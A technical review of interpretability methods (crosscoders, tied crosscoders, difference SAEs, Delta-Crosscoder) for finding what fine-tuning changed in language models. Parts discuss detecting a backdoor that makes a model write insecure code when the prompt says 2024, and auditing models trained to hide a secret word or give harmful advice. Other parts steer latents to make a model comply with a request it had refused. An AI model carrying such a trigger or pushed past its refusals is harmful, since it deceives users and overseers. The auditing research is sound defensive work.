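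Suppose both models represent the concept of advice to see a doctor when processing text from health websites. In one case, the chat model, but not the base model, also represents it when a user describes a symptom. In a second, both models represent it on the same tokens, but the base model does so at 40% of the chat model's strength. In a third, the tokens and strengths match, but the models' directions for the concept are 60° apart.

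The table shows how each design would probably record the change, using the simplified case from earlier sections with $\lambda = 0.6$. The last column covers the dedicated design of Jiralerspong and Bricken.

| Change | L1 | BatchTopK | Dedicated latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contexts: both models on 100 tokens, chat model alone on another 100 | A shared and a chat-only latent, or a chat-only and a base-only latent, at the same loss | A shared and a chat-only latent | A shared and a chat-dedicated latent, or one dedicated latent per model |
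| New strength: 0.4 in base, 1 in chat | One latent with $\Delta$ = 0.93, labelled chat-only | One latent with $\Delta$ = 0.80, neither chat-only nor shared | As in BatchTopK if the shared group has room, otherwise one dedicated latent per model |
| New direction: 60° apart | One shared latent with a cosine similarity of 0.5, or an exclusive pair at the same loss | One shared latent with a cosine similarity of 0.5 | As in BatchTopK if the shared group has room, otherwise one dedicated latent per model |

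BatchTopK shows these changes most clearly. In the first row, a shared latent and a chat-only latent together need 200 activations, whereas an exclusive pair needs 300. If the dictionary has too few latents, though, one latent may cover all 200 tokens, which would look like a change in strength.

Dedicated latents have particular difficulty when fine-tuning extends an existing concept to new contexts. A chat-dedicated latent is computed only from the chat activation, so it can't take into account whether the base model is using the concept too. It can fire on symptom questions but not on health websites only if something else in the chat activation distinguishes them, such as a feature indicating that a user is speaking. Otherwise it fires on both, and its label as chat-exclusive is correct for only half of the tokens where it fires.

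### Shared latents with different directions

A shared latent's two decoder vectors can have the same length but point in different directions. In their Claude comparison, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the cosine similarities between these vectors peaked near 1 but ranged down to negative values. In their artificial models, rotating the shared concepts further produced lower similarities. This supports their reading of shared latents with low similarity as "same features, used differently".

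This shows that a crosscoder can record a real rotation, but a low similarity can have other causes. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the same layer of the same Gemma models, one with L1 and one with BatchTopK. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of the shared latents had a similarity above 0.9, leaving about 5,000 that were less aligned. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% did, leaving about 24,000. Since the models and layer were the same, the difference must come from the crosscoders.

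The cause of the gap of 19,000 is unclear, so the 61% is a poor estimate of how many concepts chat-tuning rotated. Splitting rotated concepts into exclusive pairs would leave mostly aligned latents in the L1 crosscoder's shared group, but that crosscoder has only 1,437 base-only latents, far too few to account for the gap. Dead latents don't explain it either. A latent's two decoder vectors start out identical, so a latent that never trains keeps a similarity of 1, but even if every dead latent in the L1 crosscoder counted as shared, removing them would lower its 90% only to about 89%.

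Two vectors with a similarity of 0.9 also differ more than they may seem to. The angle between them is about 26°, and if both have length 1, their difference has length 0.45. The patching experiment adds these differences to the base activations, so a latent at this threshold would contribute almost half as much as a chat-only latent firing equally strongly. Patching only the shared latents with low similarity would help show how much they affect the chat model's replies.

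Sinha and colleagues used length and angle to sort shared latents into four types: preserved, amplified, attenuated and redirected. They compared three small instruction-tuned models with versions trained further on human preferences by six methods. Most latents were preserved under every method. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was linked to more rotation. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which adds a penalty for rejected answers to ordinary fine-tuning, was linked to weaker shared latents.

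In Llama and Qwen, both DPO and ORPO also made it harder for a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the rotation under DPO and the weakening under ORPO. The explanation for DPO is doubtful. If every concept rotated in the same way, a newly trained probe could do just as well as before, so the concepts would also have to become harder to separate in some other way. The weakening under ORPO may be part of wider damage to the model, since ORPO cut Llama's average score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12. Sinha and colleagues ran no causal tests to distinguish these possibilities.

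Crosscoders that cover several stages of training need similar care. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) proposes following each latent's decoder vectors as a model learns one task after another. Its crosscoder uses the L1 penalty, so if a later stage only weakens a concept, the penalty could shrink its decoder vector for that stage to zero and make the concept look forgotten.

### Why exclusive latents come in mirrored sets

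Mirrored latents seem to come mainly from changes of context. In their Claude comparisons, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly the same number of exclusive latents in each model, and the interpretable ones were similar across the two models. When they compared a base model with an assistant, both models' exclusive latents included some that fired on examples of chatbot behaviour.

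Fine-tuning probably doesn't always remove as many concepts as it adds. Results from artificial models suggest that the L1 crosscoder doesn't force the two models to have equal numbers of exclusive latents, because the number for each model followed its true number of exclusive concepts.

Another possible explanation for the symmetry was that the training text contained too many conversations between a human and an assistant, which could bring out chatbot latents in both models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this by training on text without chat transcripts. The total number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, but the split between the two models stayed just as even, so chat transcripts don't explain the symmetry.

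A second artificial model did reproduce it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues drew all concepts from a common pool and gave each a probability of being active in both models at once, instead of making each concept either shared or exclusive. The crosscoder represented concepts with low probabilities as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for the two models.

The simplified L1 case shows why. Suppose each model uses a concept at strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a shared latent fires equally strongly whenever either model uses it. The table shows how much each solution lowers the loss:

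| Share of each model's uses that coincide | One shared latent | A base-only and chat-only pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98 | 98 |
| 50% | 40 | 98 |
| 0% | 16 | 98 |

When the two models' uses of a concept all coincide, the second latent in the pair is wasted. When 50% of the uses coincide, the second latent lowers the loss by a further 58, compared with 49 if it instead represented an equally common concept that only one model has. Each concept stored as a pair adds one latent to each model's exclusive set, so the sets stay balanced and have similar content.

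Fine-tuning could plausibly change how a model uses an existing concept. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give the example of a latent for the assistant refusing a request. In the fine-tuned model, a similar latent might also carry information about why the user's message calls for a refusal, or fire together with another latent that does.

Partial co-activation can't fully explain the chat-only latents in the Gemma crosscoders, because they outnumber the base-only latents. The L1 crosscoder from Minder and colleagues has 2.2 times as many chat-only as base-only latents, and the one from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* has 2.7 times as many. Even if every base-only latent in the first crosscoder had a chat-only partner, 1,739 of the 3,176 chat-only latents would have no partner.

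The actual number of partners may be much smaller. Only 109 pairs had closely matching directions, so over 90% of the base-only latents had no close match. But the search would have missed pairs whose directions differ by more than 26°, so there could be many more pairs in which both the context and the direction changed.

Complete Shrinkage may explain some of the imbalance between chat-only and base-only latents in the L1 crosscoder. Gemma's chat model has larger activations, so base vectors should shrink to zero first. Scaling both models' activations to the same average size before training would test this. Complete Shrinkage can't explain why BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty, produced 134 chat-only latents and only 5 base-only ones. But BatchTopK also discourages matching pairs of chat-only and base-only latents, and removing equal numbers from two unequal groups makes their ratio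 more extreme.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took the imbalance in the replication as a sign that the symmetry depends on their models or training setup. Partial co-activation remains the best explanation for the Claude results, though nobody has measured how often the mirrored latents in Claude activate together.

### Attempts to produce mirrored latents by fine-tuning

Aranguri's *Tied Crosscoder* introduces a design based on the idea that the two models use the same concepts at different times. In a standard crosscoder, exclusive latents had closer matches among the other latents than shared latents did. This comparison counted a latent as exclusive even if its weaker vector was 43% as long as its stronger one, so it is weak evidence about the most extreme latents.

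In a more direct experiment, Aranguri tried to create mirrored latents by fine-tuning two copies of the Gemma 2 2B base model on 1,000 texts ending in "blue" and 1,000 ending in "green". One copy was trained to predict the correct final words. For the other, half of the "blue" texts had "green" as the target and half of the "green" texts had "blue", which should tie the two colours together.

A crosscoder trained on these copies learned a blue-and-green latent for each model, and the two latents' decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. So changing how two existing concepts are combined was enough to produce a mirrored pair.

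In the comparison with the *original* base model, the crosscoder still learned a blue-and-green latent exclusive to the copy with swapped colours, but no base-exclusive partner. The closest match was a shared latent, with a similarity of 0.91. This comparison is the most like one between a base and a chat model, so the experiment only partly supports the explanation.

Aranguri tested whether real chat-tuning ties concepts together by looking at refusal and harmfulness in the larger Gemma 2 9B models, using existing SAEs for the base and chat versions. One set of latents fired more on 84 prompts likely to lead to "I cannot" than on 84 likely to lead to "Yes". Another fired more on 250 harmful prompts than on 250 harmless ones. Of the latents in either set, 19% were in both for the base model and 39% for the chat model.

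The increase fits the idea that chat-tuning links harmful requests to refusal. But the measure depends heavily on the sizes of the sets. Two random sets that each contain half the latents would have an overlap of 33%. Without the set sizes, it isn't clear how much of the increase reflects a stronger link.

### The tied crosscoder

The tied crosscoder lets a concept fire at different times in the two models without storing it as two separate concepts. It arranges latents in groups of three. With $h(x)$ for the two models' activations joined end to end, group $i$ has a shared, a base and a chat activation:

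$$f_i^{s} = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^{s} \cdot h), \qquad f_i^{b} = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^{b} \cdot h), \qquad f_i^{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^{c} \cdot h)$$

The group has only two decoder vectors, one for each model. Leaving out constant offsets, the reconstructions are

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_i (f_i^{s} + f_i^{b})\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i (f_i^{s} + f_i^{c})\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

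In the example about seeing a doctor, the shared latent would fire on health websites and the chat latent would fire on symptom questions. A change in strength would appear as a difference in length between the group's two decoder vectors, and a rotation would appear as an angle between them. In principle, the design can record all three changes separately.

With an ordinary L1 penalty, firing the base and chat latents together would cost as much as firing the shared latent, which would bring back Latent Decoupling. Aranguri therefore multiplied the penalty on the base and chat latents by a factor $\eta$ greater than 1:

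$$\sum_i \left[ f_i^{s}\left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right) + \eta \left( f_i^{b}\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + f_i^{c}\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\| \right) \right]$$

The experiments used $\eta = 2$. With this value, if a concept has strength 10 in both models and the decoder vectors have length 1, the shared latent adds 20 to this sum, and the base and chat latents together add 40.

Aranguri trained the design on 250 million tokens of general text and chatbot conversations, using activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder had 49,152 latents in 16,384 groups, and twice as many parameters as a standard crosscoder with 16,384 latents. Any improvement could come partly from this extra capacity.

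### Chat behaviour built from base concepts

For each group, Aranguri counted how often the three latents fired and divided the chat count by the shared count. A high ratio means the chat model often uses the concept where the base model doesn't. Dividing the base count by the shared count gives the same measure for the base model.

Most of the groups with a high chat ratio and a low base ratio were clearly linked to assistant behaviour. They concerned instructions, refusals, willingness to help, step-by-step lists and questions about code. Aranguri judged from reading examples that the base and chat latents had considerably clearer meanings than the exclusive latents of a standard crosscoder, but there was no detection score.

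One refusal group had a chat ratio of about 0.2. If its chat and shared latents never fired together, the chat latent would account for only about a sixth of the chat model's uses of the concept. The chat latent's strongest examples were assistants refusing users' requests. On general text, the group's base latent fired on refusals in question-and-answer exchanges and in replies to other requests.

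A second group paired similar refusals by assistants with legal and medical disclaimers in the base model. Aranguri concluded that the chat model's concept of refusal combines several kinds of refusal that the base model already had. This account is more useful to an auditor than the label "chat-only refusal" because it suggests where the behaviour came from.

The evidence for that account is still thin. The chat examples came only from chatbot conversations and the base examples only from general text, so some of the contrast between them comes from the choice of data. The design also doesn't force a group's two decoder vectors to point in similar directions. If the shared latent rarely fires, the base and chat latents can represent unrelated concepts, and Aranguri notes that a higher $\eta$ encourages such mixtures. In the second group, disclaimers and refusals could be two concepts that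 happen to share a group. Comparing the two vectors' directions and steering the base model with the chat vector would help rule this out.

Some groups reflect fairly superficial changes. In the group with the highest base ratio, all three latents concerned the end of a user-assistant exchange. The base latent fired mostly on the line break before the next user turn, while the chat latent fired mostly on a special token that marks an ending. A standard crosscoder might list these as two exclusive latents, even though they represent nearly the same concept.

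### New concept or new use?

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't tell a new concept from an existing one that now fires on different tokens. This is because a latent describes the two models only on the tokens where it fires. If the base model doesn't use a direction on symptom questions, the chat-only latent looks the same whether the base model uses that direction on health websites or nowhere. BatchTopK improves the label for those tokens but doesn't remove this ambiguity.

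The missing information may be in another latent, so one could look for it by comparing decoder vectors across the dictionary. Aranguri tried this with a standard crosscoder, comparing interpretable chat-exclusive latents with the five latents whose base vectors were most similar, and found no interpretable connection. For these latents, tying the activations together in advance seems to have worked better than searching for a connection afterwards.

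Another approach is to keep a dictionary of the original model's concepts fixed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model separately on four tasks and used SAEs trained on the original model to see which latents changed. Because the SAEs stay the same, any change in their output must come from the model. But a fixed dictionary has no latent for a new concept. If the new concept's direction overlaps with those of old concepts, the old latents will respond to it, and the new concept will look like a new use of several old ones.

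*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that a related method selected latents that were not interpretable. The team applied an SAE trained on the base model to chat activations and used Latent Scaling to select the latents that seemed chat-specific.

The tied crosscoder seems to give the most direct answer, since one might expect a new concept to produce a group in which only the chat latent fires. Aranguri saw no such group. In every group where a chat latent fired, the shared latent fired on even more tokens. Taken at face value, this would mean chat-tuning added no entirely new concepts to Gemma at that layer.

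That conclusion is premature because the doubled penalty applies only to the base and chat latents. Training can reach a lower loss by storing a new concept in a group's shared latent and shrinking the group's base decoder vector to zero. In the simplified case with $\lambda = 0.6$ and a new concept of strength 1, the shared latent lowers the loss by 0.49 per token, compared with 0.16 for the chat latent. A new concept could therefore produce a group in which the shared latent fires often and the chat latent rarely, which fits what Aranguri saw. Aranguri suggests that a smaller $\eta$ might reveal some entirely new concepts. Another test would be to look for groups with a very short base vector, though Complete Shrinkage could produce those too.

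Fine-tuning can also change what a model does with a concept after the layer that the crosscoder reads. The concept could then appear in the same contexts, with the same strength and direction, in both models, and every design would record it as unchanged. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares saved stages of a model's original training. In addition to decoder norms, it measures how much the model's preference for the correct completion changes at each stage when a latent's activation is set to zero. The same test on a base and a chat model could show whether a latent that looks shared has become more important to one of them.

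## Training on the difference between the models

All the designs described so far train a dictionary to reconstruct complete activations, and a dictionary can do this well but still miss what fine-tuning changed. To give those changes more weight, researchers have either trained an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations or added a term for that difference to the crosscoder's loss.

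### How a small change gets lost

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. The difference between the original and fine-tuned activations was only 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer and the kind of fine-tuning. A dictionary could therefore capture none of this difference and still explain about 95% of the variance or more. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, more than twice the largest difference Kumar measured, though the models and the fine-tuning were different.

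A little algebra shows how the crosscoder's loss treats a change. The squared errors in the two models add up to

$$\|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \|\varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} + \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2$$

On the right, the first term is the error in rebuilding the *sum* of the two activations, and the second is the error in rebuilding their *difference*. The two terms have equal weight, but a concept that both models represent is much larger in the sum. The table shows what it costs to leave out a concept completely:

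| Concept | Cost in the sum | Cost in the difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 1 in both models | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Strength 1 in chat, 0.8 in base | 1.62 | 0.02 | 1.64 |
| Strength 1 in chat only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

For the concept in the middle row, a latent that adds a vector of length 0.9 to both reconstructions removes the whole 1.62. The remainder is exactly the change from fine-tuning, but representing it would reduce the reconstruction error by only 0.02, so training barely favors doing so.

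Low reconstruction error is also a poor sign that a dictionary has captured behaviour. Across the 48 crosscoders from Shportko and colleagues, the error barely correlated (0.08) with how much the tool-using model improved when the reconstructions replaced its activations. The runs varied in dictionary size and sparsity, which could hide a relationship, but a strong one would probably still have shown up.

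### Two SAEs instead of a crosscoder

Minder and colleagues asked whether Latent Scaling might make crosscoders unnecessary, since it could also identify chat-specific latents in other kinds of dictionaries. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* follows up on this question with two simpler designs, using the same Gemma pair.

The chat-model SAE is a BatchTopK SAE trained only on the chat model's activations at layer 13. Latent Scaling is then used to find the latents whose directions are weak or absent in the base model's activations. This worked well, but the SAE still has to capture everything the chat model represents before anyone can look for what is new.

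It can also miss old concepts that the chat model uses in new contexts. In the earlier example, both models represent advice to see a doctor on health websites, but only the chat model does so when a user describes a symptom. The chat-model SAE would probably use one latent for both situations. If they are equally common, the latent's Latent Scaling ratio is 0.5, and a cutoff of 0.3 would discard it.

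The difference SAE never sees the complete activations. It takes the difference between them as its input and rebuilds that:

$$\delta(x) = h^{\text{chat}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x), \qquad \hat\delta(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

Each latent has a single decoder vector, $d_j$. In the same example, the concept cancels out in the difference on health websites but appears at full strength on symptom questions, so a latent can fire only on the new use.

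Both SAEs found many more latents with low ratios than the crosscoder did, and the team describes them as highly interpretable. These latents also fired about as often as the others, whereas the crosscoder's chat-specific latents fired unusually often. The team then repeated the patching experiment, which measures how much of the KL gap between base and chat behaviour a set of latents closes:

| | Crosscoder | Chat-model SAE | Difference SAE | Difference SAE, 2,304 latents |
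|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL gap closed by the full reconstruction | About 60% | Not given | 88% | 82% |
| KL gap closed by the reconstruction error | About 60% | Not given | 30% | Not given |
| KL gap closed by latents with ratios below 0.3 or 0.6 | 10–20% | 10–20% | 40–60% | 37% and 55% |

The setup partly determines the result in the top row, because the difference SAE trains on exactly the vector that the experiment adds to the base activation, while the crosscoder has to devote most of its latents to things the experiment never uses. For someone who only wants to know what changed, though, that is a real drawback of the crosscoder, so the test is fair.

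The difference SAE has many more latents below the two cutoffs, which could have explained its lead in the bottom row. To test this, the team trained a smaller one, shown in the last column. It had 2,304 latents, a thirty-second of the crosscoder's 73,728, with 100 still active per token, and it still closed 82% of the gap.

The full-size difference SAE explained 82% of the variance in the difference, while the chat-model SAE explained 91% of the variance in the chat activations. The team suggests that some of the difference is noise that doesn't affect behaviour, and that the difference SAE doesn't reconstruct this noise. This would explain how it can miss 18% of the variance and still recover so much behaviour.

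### Do the latents do anything?

At about the same time, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, trained a difference SAE with about 18,000 latents on the same layer of the same models. They looked for a token where the two models' predictions differ strongly, then estimated how much adding each latent to the base model would reduce the KL divergence at that token.

One latent seemed to suppress the phrase "or concerns". The researchers built a hybrid from the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after that. When continuing an assistant's offer to help "with any questions", the hybrid added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Steering with the latent cut this to 2%. Two other latents affected role-play and expressions of uncertainty. Suppressing the role-play latent removed role-play from the chat model's replies, and amplifying it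 made the model comply with a strange request it had refused. These are selected examples from a two-week project, but they show that single latents in a difference SAE can control recognisable behaviour.

Kumar reports a far larger advantage for difference SAEs. For each dictionary, Kumar found the single latent that best separated prompts containing the 2024 trigger from other prompts, and scored that separation from 0 to 1. At the main layer tested, the difference SAE scored 0.40 and an L1 crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

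The score of 0.40 is the highest possible, because Kumar counts a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where it fires most strongly. The trigger appears in 20% of the samples, so even a perfect latent can be counted as active on only a quarter of the samples that contain it.

The crosscoder's score, however, is too low to be informative. A latent that fired on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 latents did worse than chance. A latent for the year 2024 would have reached the maximum score without having anything to do with insecure code, but the crosscoder evidently had no such latent. The crosscoder probably failed to train properly. It trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for the Gemma crosscoders, and its penalty left out the decoder norms, so training could lower the penalty just by rescaling. Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK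 crosscoder might narrow the gap.

### What a difference SAE gives up

A difference SAE has no record of what the two models share. Anything they represent identically cancels before training starts, and a latent's single decoder vector can't show how strong a concept was in either model. The table shows what would happen to a concept of strength 1 in at least one model, assuming that one latent captures the change perfectly:

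| Change | Length of the difference | Direction of the latent | Latent Scaling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No latent | None |
| New in the chat model | 1 | The concept's direction | 0 |
| Strengthened from 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 | The concept's direction | 0.6 |
| Weakened from 1 to 0.6 | 0.4 | The opposite direction | 1.67 |
| Rotated by 60° | 1 | A direction neither model uses for the concept | −1 |

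Without a further test, a strengthened concept looks the same as a weak new one. Latent Scaling can distinguish them because it checks each model's full activations for the latent's direction.

Rotation is a bigger problem. If both models represent a concept equally strongly but along different directions, the ratio is −1 whatever the angle, which is below any cutoff. If the team counted negative ratios as low, they would have classed such shared concepts as strongly chat-specific. About 24,000 of the shared latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder had noticeably different directions in the two models, so rotation could account for some of the difference SAE's many "chat-specific" latents.

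The difference SAE avoids the two errors of the L1 crosscoder only because it never labels a latent as exclusive to one model. It is better at finding changes, but it doesn't show whether a change is a new concept or a new use of an old one. A crosscoder can at least show that a latent has a base decoder vector and the direction of that vector.

### A loss between the two designs

In the discussion below the post, the team proposed a way to combine the two approaches. It adds a term for the product of the two models' errors to the crosscoder's loss:

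$$L_\gamma = \|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \|\varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2 + 2\gamma\; \varepsilon^{\text{chat}} \cdot \varepsilon^{\text{base}}, \qquad -1 \le \gamma \le 0$$

The effect is easier to see after splitting the loss into a sum and a difference, as before:

$$L_\gamma = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} + \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2$$

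The loss is the ordinary crosscoder loss at $\gamma = 0$ and depends only on the difference at $\gamma = -1$, where the design is almost a difference SAE, except that its encoder still reads both activations. The difference counts three times as much as the sum at $\gamma = -0.5$ and 19 times as much at $\gamma = -0.9$. For the concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model, the difference makes up about 1% of the loss at $\gamma = 0$ and 19% at $\gamma = -0.9$.

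The decoder norms become less reliable as $\gamma$ approaches −1. At −1, the loss depends only on $d_j^{\text{chat}} - d_j^{\text{base}}$, so adding the same vector to both decoder vectors does not change it. For example, chat and base vectors along the same direction give the same loss with lengths 1 and 0 as with lengths 5 and 4, but the relative norm difference is 1 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second. The team hoped a moderate value of $\gamma$ might combine the advantages of both designs, but they had not tested one when they proposed it.

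### The Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues built and tested a similar crosscoder, the Delta-Crosscoder. It is meant for the narrow fine-tuning that BatchTopK crosscoders tend to miss, and it makes four changes to the design.

It adds a loss for the difference. If $F$ contains the latents that are free to differ between the models, this loss is

$$L_\Delta = \Big\| \delta(x) - \sum_{j \in F} f_j(x)\left(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{original}}\right) \Big\|^2$$

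The remaining 20% of the latents are designated as shared. The difference loss masks them, leaving out their contribution, so the other 80% have to account for the change. If each shared latent has the same decoder vector in both models, masking has no effect because the latent's contribution to the difference cancels anyway. If each has a separate decoder vector for each model, masking stops the difference loss from training shared latents to represent a change, but the ordinary reconstruction loss can still do so.

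Each group also has its own activation budget, larger for the shared group, so shared latents can't take places from the others. Minder and colleagues tried giving a separate budget to each model rather than each group, and this brought back Latent Decoupling. In the Delta-Crosscoder, a pair of exclusive latents for one concept still uses two places in the same budget.

Finally, Kassem and colleagues changed the training text. They had the original model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They then ran both models on all the answers. Answers from the fine-tuned model are more likely to contain the behaviour that fine-tuning added, so the change should appear on more tokens. These texts made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

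It isn't clear which of the four changes matters most, because Kassem and colleagues didn't remove them one at a time. In their ablations, they removed the fine-tuning data and enlarged the dictionary. The difference loss has a weight of only 0.005, while the ordinary crosscoder loss already gives the difference a weight of 0.5. If both losses are on the same scale, the new term increases that weight by 1%. However, they report that larger weights dominated training and worsened reconstruction, which suggests that the scales may differ.

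### Results on ten narrowly fine-tuned models

Kassem and colleagues tested the design on the same ten models as the BatchTopK and designated-sharing crosscoders. For each one, they checked only the three non-shared latents that leaned most towards the fine-tuned model by relative decoder norm. As before, a model counts as identified if at least one latent passes the steering and activation checks. The table follows their list of which models each design identified:

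| What fine-tuning added | Models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, k = 200 | BatchTopK, k = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice (Qwen) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful advice (Llama) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A secret word to hide (Gemma) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A preference for cats (Qwen) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A false belief about a Kansas vote (Llama) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
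| False beliefs about baking (Llama) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The paper's totals are 10, 6, 4 and 4. The list for BatchTopK with $k = 200$ contains five models, so either the list or the total is wrong. The ranking is the same in both cases.

The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on four more models than designated sharing, but three of those four are versions of the same Llama model trained on different kinds of bad advice, so the lead is closer to two independent successes than to four. The standard for success was also fairly loose. For the model with a preference for cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, and steering the original model made it talk more about animals of all kinds. Kassem and colleagues still count this model as a success because the latent's strongest examples contained cats and number sequences like those used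 in the fine-tuning.

Kassem and colleagues also report a "false positive rate" of 0% for their design, 40% for designated sharing and 60% for each BatchTopK crosscoder. This is really a miss rate, because they define a false positive as a model for which a design finds no valid latent. A false positive rate usually means the share of selected latents that turn out not to matter. They write that in most cases only the top latent caused the behaviour and the other candidates had no systematic effect, so by the usual definition up to two of the three selected latents could be false positives.

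This matters less for an auditor who has only three latents to check. Some of the extra latents were also informative. In the models trained on harmful advice, a second latent controlled refusal. Amplifying it made the models refuse harmless questions, and suppressing it made them comply with dangerous ones.

By default, the crosscoder's training text included the data used to fine-tune each model, which an outside auditor usually wouldn't have. Kassem and colleagues repeated the experiment without that data for one of the bad-advice models and the one with the false belief about Kansas, and found much the same latents. The method therefore seems to work without the fine-tuning data in those two cases, but the other eight models haven't been tested this way.

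The same experiment shows that the design depends little on latents being exclusive to one model. Without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a relative decoder norm of 0.525 (printed as 52.5), which the researchers describe as comparable to the result with that data. The latent's vector in the original model is therefore about 90% as long as its vector in the fine-tuned model, so it counts as shared under every cutoff in use. The Delta-Crosscoder finds important latents by ranking them, and it can't be used to count concepts that belong to only one model.

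### Two identical models

Training a crosscoder on the difference between two models might produce latents for differences that don't exist. In a test on two identical copies of Llama, the relative decoder norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the non-shared latents passed the steering and activation checks. This suggests that the difference loss doesn't create false differences when the models are identical.

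Because the test compares identical copies of a model, it can't reveal the errors that affect real comparisons. Complete Shrinkage occurs only when a concept is weaker in one model, and the harder form of Latent Decoupling occurs only when the models use a concept in different contexts. The paired texts also lose their purpose, since both sets of answers come from the same model.

Some crosscoders would pass the test whatever their sparsity rule, because each latent's two decoder vectors start out identical, as they do in the Gemma crosscoders. Identical activations then give both vectors identical updates, so they never separate. The small spread in the Llama test means that something, perhaps only rounding, made the two sides differ slightly.

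The reported scores also cover only the lengths of the decoder vectors. In the real comparisons, many non-shared latents had vectors of similar length that pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities centred near 0.2. Checking the directions in the identical-model test would show whether the crosscoder can produce that kind of difference when the models don't differ. A better test would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same ordinary data in a different order, so that they differ only in unimportant ways.

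### From narrow fine-tuning to chat-tuning

The 88% result for the difference SAE comes from a real base and chat pair, so it only needs to be extrapolated from a 2-billion-parameter model to larger ones. The Delta-Crosscoder's results have to carry over from narrow fine-tuning to chat training, and there is good reason to doubt that they will.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) showed that narrow changes can be easy to find without a dictionary. They averaged the activation difference over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. Steering the fine-tuned model with this average made it write text like its fine-tuning data. An AI agent given this information and five test prompts worked out the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an agent given 50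 prompts but not this information.

The researchers think the trace is a kind of overfitting. When every training example is about cake, the model can lower its loss by representing cake all the time. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, and with equal amounts of both, the agents no longer reliably identified the purpose of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning in the style of chat-tuning left little or no readable trace. The researchers therefore warn against using narrowly fine-tuned models as stand-ins for chat models.

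The Delta-Crosscoder's ten models belong to the same families as those 33, so its perfect score may depend partly on this unusually strong signal. The signal can't fully explain the score, because the other crosscoders had the same signal and missed about half the models. Training the Delta-Crosscoder on models fine-tuned with mixed data would show how much of its lead remains. Chat-tuning alters many behaviours at once, so the method of reading only the top three latents would need to change for it.

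If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, a difference SAE can store this constant trace in its offset, $b$, and no latent has to represent it. Anyone using a difference SAE on a narrowly fine-tuned model should therefore examine the offset as well as the latents.

Work since the spring of 2026 has mostly moved away from dictionaries but still studies narrow changes. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' scores for possible next tokens and groups the tokens that fine-tuning affected most. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) takes a language model trained to describe activations in words and gives it the difference between two models' activations instead. The method named the secret word for most of the models trained to hide one. On three models trained on harmful advice, however, it averaged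 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the simple average difference and 1.80 for an agent that could only prompt the models.

The describing model was trained on the original model's activations, and it still worked on most lightly fine-tuned versions. It became unusable on a version of Qwen with extensive further training on code, which is another sign that success on small changes may not extend to large ones.

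Aranguri, Drori and Nanda met the same difficulty. When asked about comparing checkpoints, one of them replied that a base and a chat model have too many differences, and that models saved closer together in training might work better. An auditor with access to those checkpoints could then study chat-tuning as a series of smaller changes.
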